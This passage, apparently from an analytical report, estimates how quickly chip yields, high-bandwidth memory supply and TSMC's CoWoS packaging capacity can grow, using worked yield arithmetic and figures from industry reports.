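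Engineers then look for something the bad wafers have in common, such as being processed in the same etching chamber. They clean the chamber, adjust a recipe or redesign part of a mask. To test the change, they process half a batch the new way and half the old way, and wait to see which half has the better yield.

The hard part of raising yield is often finding out why dies fail. *Explainable AutoML (xAutoML) with adaptive modeling for yield enhancement* (2024) explains that fabs almost never have complete measurements for every step, that faulty sensors leave gaps in the data, and that the process drifts over time. Failures also become scarcer as yield improves, so engineers have fewer examples to study. In the flash-memory data the paper describes, only about 2 per cent of dies fail.

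Making more wafers speeds up yield learning only up to a point. A standard batch is 25 wafers, or about 1,600 of these large dies. If the yield is 45 per cent, chance alone typically makes the two halves of a batch differ by about 2.5 percentage points, so one batch is enough to detect a 10-point improvement and four are enough to detect a 5-point one. Real wafers vary more than chance alone would predict, but a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month starts 1,000 batches, which is plenty for such tests. The fab still can't see the final result until the wafers are finished, however many it starts.

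Suppose a process starts at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, and each round of learning removes 40 per cent of the remaining defects. A round takes six months, with four to make the wafers and two to diagnose the defects and change the process. The table shows the share of 8-square-centimetre dies that would have no defects under this plan and two more expensive ones.

| Plan | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
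|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month rounds, each removing 40% of defects | 2% | 9% | 24% | 42% |
| More engineers and trials, so each round removes 50% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Instant diagnosis, so each round takes four months | 2% | 9% | 42% | 60% |

Both kinds of spending help a great deal after a year but not at all in the first three months. Real fabs do better than this simple model predicts. They start new trials every week, work on many faults at once and process trial wafers ahead of others. They also run short sections of the process separately, which can give an answer within days. But some faults hide others, and some appear only in a finished chip.

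Better software mostly shortens the diagnosis. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys that they had made some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. A fab can then get a corrected mask sooner, but the wafers it prints with that mask still take as long to make. The paper also cites an industry analysis that links AI to quicker reviews of process changes and, in selected uses, a 3 to 5 per cent increase in equipment throughput.

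### What economists have found about learning

Economists use "learning by doing" to mean the fall in unit cost as a producer gains experience. They usually measure experience by cumulative output, and the learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If all the improvement comes from yield, a learning rate of 20 per cent means that each doubling gives 25 per cent more good dies per wafer.

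The classic study, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), uses average prices and quarterly shipments by 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices with a model in which firms with larger market shares earn larger margins. For example, with their assumed demand elasticity, a firm with a fifth of the market has a marginal cost 11 per cent below the price, after allowing for the future savings from its current output.

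Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20 per cent, with estimates for individual memory generations ranging from 10 to 27 per cent. A firm learned about three times as much from one more unit of its own output as from one more unit of a rival's, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign rivals. That ratio comes from a simplified version of their model, which they say probably exaggerates how much firms learn from each other. Experience with one generation helped little with the next, and the effect was marginally significant in only two of seven generations.

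Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied foundries (contract manufacturers such as TSMC) using 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. Their estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience and has changed a lot between versions of the work. The middle column comes from slides for Goldberg's talk *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2025).

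| What counts as experience | 2024 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output of the same technology | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 5% | 12% | 12% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 8% | 44% | 22% |

The latest figure of 22 per cent is close to Irwin and Klenow's, but the estimate has swung between versions, which suggests that the data don't determine it very well. It depends heavily on the low early prices of countries that started making a technology late. China at 90 nm, for example, charged less from the start than Taiwan and Japan had. The model attributes these low prices partly to learning from the leaders. It allows for differences in wages and constant subsidies, but Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out that some governments subsidised only the early years.

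The survey also records prices per wafer rather than per good die. If the yield rises from 45 to 60 per cent and the wafer price stays the same, the buyer gets a third more good dies, but the price data don't reflect the improvement. Contracts often divide the risk of low yield between the buyer and the foundry. Goldberg and colleagues mention one that required TSMC to deliver a yield of at least 65 per cent on the first 300 wafers.

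In the 2026 version, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of output in another country. For example, if a foundry has made 100,000 wafers of a technology and foundries in other countries have made 900,000, its total experience is equivalent to 226,000 wafers, because each foreign wafer counts as 14 per cent of one of its own. This leaves out its experience with other technologies. Making another 100,000 wafers doubles the foundry's own output but raises its total experience by only 44 per cent, which cuts its costs by 12 per cent rather than the 22 per cent that doubling the total would bring.

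Extra output has an even smaller effect on a mature process. If a fab has made the same number of wafers every year for three years, and new money raises the fourth year's output by 10 per cent, cumulative output ends that year only 2.5 per cent higher than it would have been. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, this lowers costs by 0.8 per cent.

Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) finds that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to improve yields, not simply from making more chips. Money spent on engineers and trials may therefore raise yield more than money spent on extra wafers.

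### Two new processes

TSMC started volume production of N2, its 2 nm process, in the last quarter of 2025 at two sites in Taiwan. In January 2026 it described the yield only as "good". N2 brought in 3 per cent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. N2 revenue therefore roughly tripled in one quarter, from about $1.2 billion to about $3.7 billion.

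TSMC's accounts also show the delay between starting wafers and selling them. Its days of inventory rose from 80 to 87 in the second quarter, which TSMC attributed mainly to N2, and fell to 82 in the third as it shipped more wafers.

TSMC expected the N2 ramp to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. Part of the reason is the cost of new equipment that is not yet making many wafers, and low early yields may also contribute. The 3 nm process had the same problem. In January 2026, TSMC expected the margin on 3 nm to reach the company average sometime that year, more than three years after production began.

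TSMC expects annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, and the number of good dies could grow faster if yields also improve. For example, if wafer output doubles while the yield of a large die rises from 45 to 60 per cent, the output of good dies grows by a factor of 2.7.

TSMC has given one yield figure for A14, the process after N2. In July 2026, before trial production for customers had begun, a 256-megabit test memory had a yield of close to 90 per cent. Large chips would have a much lower yield at the same defect density, because a memory that size is tiny. If it covers 10 square millimetres, the Poisson formula gives about one defect per square centimetre, and almost no 8-square-centimetre dies would be free of defects. The comparison is rough, because memory cells are packed more tightly than most logic and engineers can often repair them with spare cells.

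Samsung's 3 nm process shows how badly a ramp can go. Samsung announced the start of production in June 2022, ahead of TSMC. It had switched to a new type of transistor, gate-all-around, while TSMC kept the older type at 3 nm and switched only at N2. Samsung does not publish its yields, but press reports in late 2024 put the yield of the second version of the process at around 20 per cent. In early 2025, Samsung launched its Galaxy S25 phones with processors made by TSMC.

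If those reports referred to a phone processor of about 1 square centimetre, fewer than 1 per cent of 8-square-centimetre accelerator dies made on the same process would have been free of defects, even with strong clustering (α = 2). A shortage of money is unlikely to be the main explanation for the low yields, because Samsung was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on its chip business at the time, although much of that went to memory.

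### Taking a working process to a new fab

A company can avoid much of this trouble by building another fab for a process that already works, with the same machines and recipes.

There is no good estimate of how much learning carries over from one fab to another. Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants, and Goldberg and colleagues knew only the country where each wafer was made. Irwin and Klenow quote two conflicting accounts from the 1980s. IBM's engineers reported that their plants in Germany and Vermont immediately shared any breakthrough and that yields rose at both. A study of the Japanese industry found that learning transferred only partly, because yields often depended on conditions in a particular plant. Hatch and Mowery also find that some knowledge is lost when a process leaves the fab where engineers developed it.

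TSMC's first Arizona fab suggests that most of the yield learning from Taiwan can transfer to a new site. The fab started volume production in late 2024 with a process from TSMC's 5 nm family, and TSMC told investors that its yield was comparable to Taiwan's. Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, had said that October that the yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at similar fabs in Taiwan, according to Bloomberg. Both claims come from the company, but they fit its earlier explanation for the project's delays, which it blamed on a shortage of skilled installers and not on yield.

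A column in the Taipei Times (2024) argued that learning is tied more to the firm than to a particular process node, so new plants abroad could repeat TSMC's success if they built on its experience. The latest estimates from Goldberg and colleagues (2026) weaken the first claim. They suggest that a foundry learns more than five times as much about a technology from making a wafer of it as from making a wafer of another technology. This strengthens the case for copying a familiar process rather than starting a new one.

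The next table compares two fabs that each reach 25,000 wafers a month after 18 months. One copies a process that already has 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The other starts a new process at 0.5 and follows the six-month rounds described above.

| Months after production starts | Wafers a month | Perfect dies a month, copied process | Perfect dies a month, new process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 175,000 | 7,000 |
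| 6 | 12,000 | 350,000 | 71,000 |
| 12 | 19,000 | 555,000 | 293,000 |
| 18 | 25,000 | 730,000 | 685,000 |

The two fabs start the same number of wafers, but after six months the copied 3 nm fab makes five times as many good dies as the first fab for the new node. The new node would normally allow a better chip, which makes up for some of the difference. But for a buyer who needs accelerators in the first year after a fab opens, the 3 nm fab is worth much more.

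## Expanding high-bandwidth memory

Memory makers can lose dies both when they make the wafers and when they stack the dies. HBM output therefore depends on DRAM fabs, stacking plants and the yield of both. It also depends on the accelerator designer's approval, because a stack that Nvidia has not approved cannot go into a Rubin accelerator.

### How a stack is made

HBM begins as DRAM wafers. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each die, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to form vertical wires. It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds away the back to expose the ends of the copper. Tiny solder bumps on each die will connect its wires to those of the next die in the stack.

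The HBM4 standard limits a finished stack to a height of about 775 micrometres, the thickness of a single new 300 mm wafer. Twelve DRAM dies, a base die and the joints between them have to fit within that height, so each layer gets less than 60 micrometres, which is usually thinner than a human hair.

The base die forms the bottom layer of the stack. A machine called a thermal compression bonder picks up each thinned die, lines up its bumps with the layer below and presses it into place. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the dies and use heat and pressure to bond each one. SK Hynix melts the solder joints together in an oven and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Finally, the maker tests the whole stack at different speeds and temperatures.

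### Losses multiply with each layer

One bad joint or one faulty die can ruin a stack. If every layer has the same chance of success and failures are independent, the share of stacks that work is:

stack yield = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
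| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |

The formula somewhat underestimates yield, because stacks have spare wires that can replace a few broken ones. But it explains why makers test dies before stacking them, since one bad DRAM die can waste up to 11 good ones in a 12-layer stack. It also explains why taller stacks are difficult to make in volume. According to Wccftech, Nvidia originally planned 16-layer stacks for Rubin Ultra but cut this to 12 because of yield problems.

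The earlier wafer count assumed that 60 per cent of DRAM dies end up in working stacks. For 12-layer stacks with a 99 per cent success rate per layer, about 68 per cent of the dies would have to be good before stacking. Raising the success rate per layer from 98 to 99 per cent would produce 13 per cent more stacks from the same wafers. Engineers can make such gains in existing plants, and SK Hynix's HBM4 yields have already beaten its plan, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

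### One gigabyte of HBM for three of ordinary memory

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory to produce the same number of bits on the same process. It expected the ratio to be higher for HBM4.

Part of the difference comes from the lower density of HBM dies. SK Hynix's DDR4 is 1.85 times as dense as its HBM3. If roughly the same were true of Micron's products, lower yields would have to account for another factor of about 1.6, for example if 90 per cent of ordinary dies reached customers but only 56 per cent of HBM dies did. The 56 per cent is close to the assumed 60 per cent, although the density figures are for SK Hynix's products and the overall ratio is for Micron's.

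If high-bandwidth memory needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, the 288 gigabytes in a Rubin chip take up the area of 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

### Converting ordinary DRAM lines

The quickest way to get more HBM wafers is to switch existing DRAM lines from other products. These lines already have the machines that print and etch memory cells, but the maker also needs new masks, equipment for the vertical wires, and enough capacity to stack the extra dies.

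If that equipment is already in place, the delay is roughly one production cycle, or five to six months. If the maker has to buy and install some of it, a year is a reasonable guess. No memory maker appears to publish a standard conversion time, so both figures are rough.

If makers converted lines that process 50,000 wafers a month, they would gain enough HBM for 160,000 more Rubins a month, based on the earlier figure of 312,000 DRAM wafers per million Rubins. They would also lose about 138 million gigabytes of ordinary memory a month, as much as 8.6 million laptops need.

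Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that the shortage has already raised costs for phone, PC and console makers. AI servers also need ordinary memory, and they compete with phones for low-power DRAM. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's Rubin AI Platform Alone Will Devour More LPDDR Memory in 2027*, expects the Rubin platform to use more low-power DRAM in 2027 than Apple and Samsung combined.

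Conversion can therefore move the shortage to another part of the same server. Nvidia sells Rubins in pairs, and each pair comes with a Vera processor that can have up to 1.5 terabytes of low-power memory. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026), Nvidia decided to halve this memory because suppliers had not allocated enough for 2027. If a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of low-power memory, the 750 gigabytes saved per processor would free enough area for 250 gigabytes of HBM, nearly enough for another Rubin.

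#### What a higher HBM price does

A manufacturer has a reason to convert a line only if HBM earns more per wafer than ordinary memory. In 2026, server memory modules became more profitable than HBM, according to Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*, so makers could threaten to move capacity back to ordinary DRAM if buyers refused their HBM prices. TrendForce concludes that customers who want extra HBM may have to pay enough to make up the difference in profit.

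Suppose ordinary memory sells for $10 a gigabyte, and stacking adds $5 to the cost of a gigabyte of HBM. If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, HBM has to sell for about $35 to be equally attractive to makers. If the price of ordinary memory doubles to $20, HBM has to sell for $65. The price of HBM can therefore rise by 86 per cent without giving makers a reason to convert lines to HBM.

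TrendForce forecasts that HBM prices will rise by 122 per cent in 2027. In *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), it expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60 per cent. Dividing the growth in shipments by the rise in price gives an elasticity between 0.4 and 0.5, before subtracting the growth that would have happened without the price rise.

If HBM production uses about 400,000 wafers a month, growth of 50 to 60 per cent would require another 200,000 to 240,000 a month, unless yields or densities improve. Most of the new fabs under construction will start too late in 2027 to supply many of these wafers, so much of the growth will probably have to come from higher yields, newer processes and converted lines.

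### Building new memory fabs

New fabs can increase HBM supply without taking memory from anyone else. The table gives construction dates for the main projects, including those that resumed after a pause. Dates in 2027 and 2028 are plans.

| Project | Construction began or resumed | Output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | Full capacity at end of 2026 | 32 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, fab 1 | February 2025 | First wafers in Q4 2027 | 32–34 |
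| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | November 2025 | 2028 | 26–37 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | October 2023 | First wafers in mid-2027 | about 44 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | May 2026 | Shipments around 2028 | 20–31 |

The Hiroshima dates come from a Nikkei report in November 2025, and Samsung's from its announcement that month.

#### SK Hynix's M15X

SK Hynix's M15X fab, a fast project, is due to take about 32 months from the restart of construction to full capacity. The company restarted work on the building in April 2024, after a pause during the previous downturn, and opened the clean room in October 2025. It plans to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 to make more HBM4, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). That schedule allows about 14 months after the clean room opened to equip the fab and ramp up production.

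SK Hynix's DRAM shipments grew by about 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while its average price rose by a percentage in the high twenties, according to Nexithon Technologies. The ratio of shipment growth to price growth is roughly 0.36, but output from M15X belongs in the baseline because SK Hynix had committed to the fab more than two years earlier.

#### SK Hynix's Yongin cluster

In 2019, SK Hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, for four fabs and hoped to start building in 2022. Permits and a dispute over water supply delayed the project. In July 2024, the company planned to start the first fab in March 2025 and finish it in May 2027 (The Korea Times, 2024). It broke ground a month early, in February 2025 (Yi, *SK hynix invests $15.1B to build first fab plant*).

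SK Hynix then brought forward the opening of the first clean room from May 2027 to February 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*. The time from groundbreaking to clean room fell only from 26 months to 24, even though the company had an operating margin of 80 per cent and a strong reason to hurry.

Lee Hyung-doo (2026) reports in ETNews that the first phase was 85.58 per cent complete by early November 2026, with the first production wafers due in the fourth quarter of 2027. A fab that starts production that late can add little HBM before 2028, although Evertiq describes this phase as going into full-scale operation in 2027.

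The first clean room is only one of six. SK Hynix approved the other five in February 2026 and plans to invest in them until the end of 2030, according to Argus' *S Korea's SK Hynix invests $15bn in semiconductor plant* (2026). Building the whole fab will cost about 31 trillion won ($21.5 billion). Work on its second phase began in April 2026 and should finish in June 2028. If production again starts eight to ten months after the clean room is ready, the first wafers from that phase would arrive between February and April 2029. They could arrive earlier if SK Hynix opens part of the phase before finishing the building.

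In October 2026, SK Hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company would put up building shells early, open clean rooms in stages and install tools according to demand (Jeong Yun-mi and Hwang Jin-jung, News1, 2026). He also said that moving to finer processes was becoming a harder way to raise output. SK Hynix will therefore need more clean-room space to achieve the same growth.

On 29 June 2026, SK Hynix brought forward the planned completion of its fourth Yongin fab from 2045 to 2033. The change was part of an investment plan of 1,100 trillion won, or about $710 billion (Song 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*). If the first fab counts as a 2027 project, the new schedule allows an average of two years for each of the other three, down from six.

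The 12-year acceleration adds little supply before 2029. SK Hynix approved 35.2 trillion won for the second Yongin fab only in August 2026, according to Edaily. Even a fab that broke ground that month and took as long as the first one would produce its first wafers between April and June 2029.

SK Hynix warned that faster construction would not be enough to meet AI demand, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). The company expects annual investment in AI data centres to grow by 49 per cent a year, from $466 billion in 2025 to $3.379 trillion in 2030. But iNews24 reports that it plans to double its memory production capacity over five years, which is growth of only 15 per cent a year. Higher density could narrow the gap, and spending on data centres does not directly measure demand for memory. SK Hynix also benefits if customers expect a long shortage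 and sign contracts early.

#### Samsung and Micron

Samsung started building P5, its fifth fab in Pyeongtaek, in 2023 and stopped in early 2024 when the memory market was weak. In November 2025 it decided to resume work on the frame and aimed to start production in 2028. Its long-term investment plan, set out in *Future Business·Management Plan* (2026), also includes an HBM fab in Onyang, where it already packages chips.

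Micron began building its first Idaho fab in October 2023. In December 2025 it moved its expected first wafers from the second half of 2027 to mid-2027. Even on the new schedule, going from the start of construction to first output will take about 44 months, almost exactly as long as at TSMC's first Arizona fab.

In January 2026, Micron chose a faster way to add capacity, agreeing to buy a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the local chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion. The site already had a clean room, and Micron expected significant DRAM output from the second half of 2027, 18 to 23 months after the agreement. Buying a fab saves time only if a suitable one is for sale, and Powerchip's customers lose whatever the fab was making.

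If new projects take as long as these, money committed in December 2026 would produce the first extra memory on roughly these dates:

| Route | Months | First output |
|---|---|---|
| Convert a DRAM line | 6–12 | June–December 2027 |
| Buy and convert an existing fab | 18–23 | June–November 2028 |
| Build on a prepared site in South Korea | 32–34 | August–October 2029 |
| Build in the United States | 44 | August 2030 |

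The dates assume that tools arrive on time, including the EUV machines that memory makers compete with TSMC to buy. The stacks must also pass the buyer's tests before they can go into accelerators.

### Bonders and stacking plants

Turning extra DRAM dies into HBM requires stacking them with machines called bonders. The South Korean company Hanmi Semiconductor is a leading supplier of bonders, and Hanwha Semitech and ASMPT also make them. SK Hynix's 2024 and 2025 orders from Hanmi and Hanwha generally called for delivery within about six months. The wait may be longer now that all three memory makers are expanding.

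As with etching tools, a maker can order bonders while a new fab is under construction, so the wait for bonders matters mostly when it converts an existing line. If the maker orders bonders when it starts the wafers, and the wafers take four months to reach the stacking plant, the bonders arrive two months after the wafers. Taller stacks also need more bonding capacity, since a 12-layer stack takes 50 per cent more bonding steps than an 8-layer one.

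The machines also need clean-room space. Micron started building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025 and expected it to contribute to supply in 2027. In July 2026 SK Hynix decided to bring forward planned capacity at P&T7, its new packaging plant in Cheongju, without adding to the eventual total. It approved 7.09 trillion won to speed up the plant but left the total budget at 19 trillion won, as Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix speeds P&T7 cleanroom rollout, keeps overall budget at KRW19 trillion*.

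### Qualification

Before Nvidia buys a new kind of HBM in volume, it tests samples from each maker in an approval process called qualification. The stacks must run at the required speed without using too much power or overheating, both alone and inside a complete accelerator.

If a stack fails because of its design, the maker has to change the design, produce new wafers, stack the dies and submit new samples. With a production cycle of about five months, two failed attempts can take up nearly a year. Paying more for the finished stacks does not shorten that cycle.

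Samsung's experience with HBM3E shows how much qualification can hold back supply. Samsung announced a 12-layer stack in February 2024. In May 2024, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had not passed Nvidia's tests because of problems with heat and power use, which Samsung disputed. Nvidia reportedly approved the 12-layer version only in September 2025, a year after SK Hynix began mass-producing its own.

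In early 2024 TrendForce expected Samsung to have capacity for about 130,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of the year, nearly half of the industry's total. But in the second quarter of 2025 Samsung had only 17 per cent of the HBM market, according to the research firm Counterpoint. US restrictions on HBM sales to China, imposed in December 2024, contributed to the gap, and Samsung may not have installed all the capacity it planned. Still, a forecast based on Samsung's planned capacity would have greatly overestimated the memory available for Nvidia's accelerators.

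Qualification slowed HBM4 too. In the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia raised the required speed to more than 11 gigabits per second per data pin. All three makers had to modify their designs and resubmit samples, and mass production slipped to the end of the first quarter of 2026 or later, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Mass Production Delayed to End of 1Q26 By Spec Upgrades* (2026). Nvidia denied any delay and told Tom's Hardware that its suppliers were on track to ship in the second half of 2026.

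These accounts fit together more easily if TrendForce was counting from the first production wafers. Wafers started in late March would become finished stacks around late August. TrendForce also reported that Nvidia had postponed Rubin to sell more Blackwells, so the new speed requirement was not the only reason for the later date.

### Did Nvidia relax Rubin's memory speed?

Nvidia has lowered Rubin's official memory bandwidth, the amount of data its memory can deliver each second. Amir (2026) reported the change in October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The figure fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second, according to the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.

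With eight stacks of 2,048 pins and eight bits to a byte, the required speed per pin is:

bandwidth × 8 ÷ (8 × 2,048)

This gives 10.7 gigabits per second for the old target and 9.4 for the new one. Before this cut, Nvidia had raised Rubin's target from the 13 terabytes per second it first announced to 20.5, according to SemiAnalysis. The new target is still 48 per cent above the original.

Nexithon Technologies argues that Nvidia lowered the requirement so that more memory would qualify. This is an inference, since Nvidia has not given a reason, but other reports make it plausible. TrendForce (2025) had said that Nvidia might drop the faster specification, or use different grades of memory in different products, if supplies were too small. Wccftech reported that poor base dies from Micron and SK Hynix were making it hard to run Rubin's memory at higher speeds.

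Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* also linked a lower bandwidth target to supply constraints. This evidence is weaker because the article reported that Micron had left Rubin's HBM4 supply chain, while Wccftech reports that Micron has announced volume production for Rubin.

Some evidence against the supply explanation is that Nvidia reduced the speed of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, by 17 per cent at the same time. A shortage of fast HBM would not explain that, but a problem with power or with the processor itself might have affected both the memory and NVLink.

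Nvidia made a larger cut to the memory bandwidth of the eight-GPU version of Rubin, from 176 to 130 terabytes per second for the whole system. If each GPU still has eight stacks, its memory needs to run at only 7.9 gigabits per second per pin, just below the range of 8 to 11.7 that TrendForce gives for Rubin. Nvidia may be putting slower memory in this version and saving the faster stacks for its larger systems.

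Lowering the speed requirement can increase supply quickly because finished stacks vary in speed. Suppose their maximum speeds follow a bell curve with an average of 10.5 gigabits per second and a standard deviation of 1. About 42 per cent would meet a requirement of 10.7, and 86 per cent would meet one of 9.4, so the lower requirement would roughly double the number of usable stacks without any extra wafers. These figures are invented, and the real gain is probably smaller, since makers can sell some of the slower stacks to other customers.

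Nvidia gives up 13 per cent of each accelerator's memory bandwidth by accepting slower memory stacks. If the lower requirement lets it build at least 15 per cent more accelerators, their combined bandwidth still rises. Once almost every stack qualifies, lowering the requirement again makes very few more stacks usable.

Nvidia can also stretch the supply of DRAM by using shorter stacks. In August 2026 it reportedly asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 (Wang 2026, *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight*). It has also tested versions of Rubin Ultra with 192 and 256 gigabytes of HBM, according to iNews24. Eight 8-layer stacks of 24-gigabit dies would provide 192 gigabytes.

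Shorter stacks also fail less often, which adds slightly to the gain. At a 99 per cent success rate per layer, the same supply of DRAM dies makes 56 per cent more 8-layer stacks than 12-layer ones, compared with 50 per cent if no stacks failed. With 8-layer stacks, each accelerator has a third less memory, so it may take more accelerators to run a large model. The extra stacks also need 56 per cent more base dies.

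## Expanding advanced packaging

TSMC packages most accelerators. By trade-press estimates, it roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year from 2023 to 2026, but its customers were still short of packaging in late 2026.

### How CoWoS works

The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a solid piece of silicon as the interposer. TSMC takes a blank wafer, etches deep holes into it, fills them with copper and prints a few layers of wiring on top. The wafer needs no transistors, and its wires are more than 30 times as wide as the finest ones on a 3 nm chip.

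Machines then place tested processor dies and memory stacks on the wafer, so that solder bumps under each part touch matching pads. Heat melts the bumps to connect them. Resin fills the gaps underneath, and a harder plastic holds the parts in place. TSMC grinds the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows through, adds larger solder bumps there and saws the wafer into units. That completes the "chip on wafer" half of the process. In the "on substrate" half, each unit goes onto its substrate, gets a lid or stiffening frame, and goes to final test.

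Solid silicon interposers are harder to make at larger sizes. A lithography machine prints at most one reticle at a time, so an interposer larger than that takes several exposures, and the wires have to line up exactly where the exposures join. Silicon also expands less than the substrate when the two heat up, which can bend or crack a large, thin interposer.

CoWoS-L, the version Rubin uses, has silicon only where the wiring must be finest. Small silicon bridges under the edges of neighbouring parts carry the fast signals between them. The rest of the interposer is a cheaper layer of moulded plastic and coarser copper wiring. If the silicon had 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre, the Poisson formula would give a yield of 71 per cent for an all-silicon interposer of Rubin's size, 34 square centimetres, and 99.5 per cent for a bridge of half a square centimetre. TSMC can also discard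 a bad bridge before it spoils any other parts.

CoWoS-S can join up to two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and bigger combinations need CoWoS-L, according to TrendForce research reported by Su Yuanhe (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Nvidia and AMD already use CoWoS-L, and TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt it in 2027. Machines must place the bridges in CoWoS-L very accurately, and a package made of several materials can warp as it heats up. SemiAnalysis blamed these problems for part of the delay to Nvidia's Blackwell in 2024.

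### Why packaging should respond faster than wafers

Interposer wiring is coarse enough to print with older lithography machines, so a packaging line can expand without waiting for EUV machines from ASML. Most packaging tools cost a few million dollars or less, while a standard EUV machine costs more than $200 million. TSMC spends only 10 to 20 per cent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Wei said the company moves money between wafer fabs and packaging depending on which tools are holding up production.

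Packaging also needs a less strict clean room than 3 nm chipmaking does, so a company can convert a factory built for other products. In August 2024 TSMC agreed to buy a display-panel factory in Tainan from Innolux for about $530 million. Press reports date the arrival of the first tools to around April 2025 and the first production to late that year.

Building a new plant on a new site takes much longer. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. That is 27 to 29 months, about as long as the first phase of TSMC's Fab 18 took.

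The table applies these times to money committed in December 2026. For a plant with clean-room space ready, it allows seven to nine months for tools to arrive and an assumed two to three months to install and qualify them.

| Route | Months | First extra packages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty clean room in an existing plant | 9–12 | September–December 2027 |
| Bought and converted building | 14–16 | February–April 2028 |
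| New site in the United States | 27–29 | March–May 2029 |

An empty clean room could therefore be equipped and producing packages at least ten months before a new 3 nm fab using EUV machines from ASML's 2028 schedule could produce wafers.

### Capacity since 2023

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Its managers declined to give a figure for 2026 on their October 2025 call, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. The figures below are estimates from analysts and the trade press, which mostly rely on information from companies that sell tools to TSMC.

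| End of year | Wafers a month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,000–17,500 | – |
| 2024 | 30,000–35,000 | about 100% |
| 2025 | 70,000 | 100–133% |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 86% |
| 2027, minimum | 200,000 | 54% |
| 2027, optimistic | 240,000–260,000 | 85–100% |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 0–30% |

The figures for 2024 to 2027 come from equipment makers quoted by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). The 2023 figure is worked backwards from TSMC's October 2024 statement, reported by TechPowerUp, that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand. The least reliable figure, for 2028, comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of Taiwanese reporting. Under the optimistic forecast, TSMC would reach the same level a year earlier.

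From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, capacity grew by 95 to 105 per cent a year. If it reaches 260,000 at the end of 2028, growth over the next two years will average 41 per cent a year. Estimates for 2026 range from 90,000 to 140,000, so growth in that year could have been from 29 to 100 per cent.

TSMC's forecast that capacity will grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027 allows a rough check. At exactly 80 per cent, capacity of 200,000 in 2027 implies about 10,600 in 2022, which fits the estimate of at least 15,000 in 2023.

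Eastmoney also reports that TSMC originally planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, so it beat its plan by about 18 per cent. The extra 20,000 wafers could hold about 235,000 Rubins a month. By comparison, ASML was considering 11 per cent more EUV machines than planned, and only in 2028. Eastmoney doesn't say when TSMC made its original plan, but tools take 9 to 12 months to get running, so TSMC must have ordered most of the extra tools by about March 2026.

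### Why the shortage persisted

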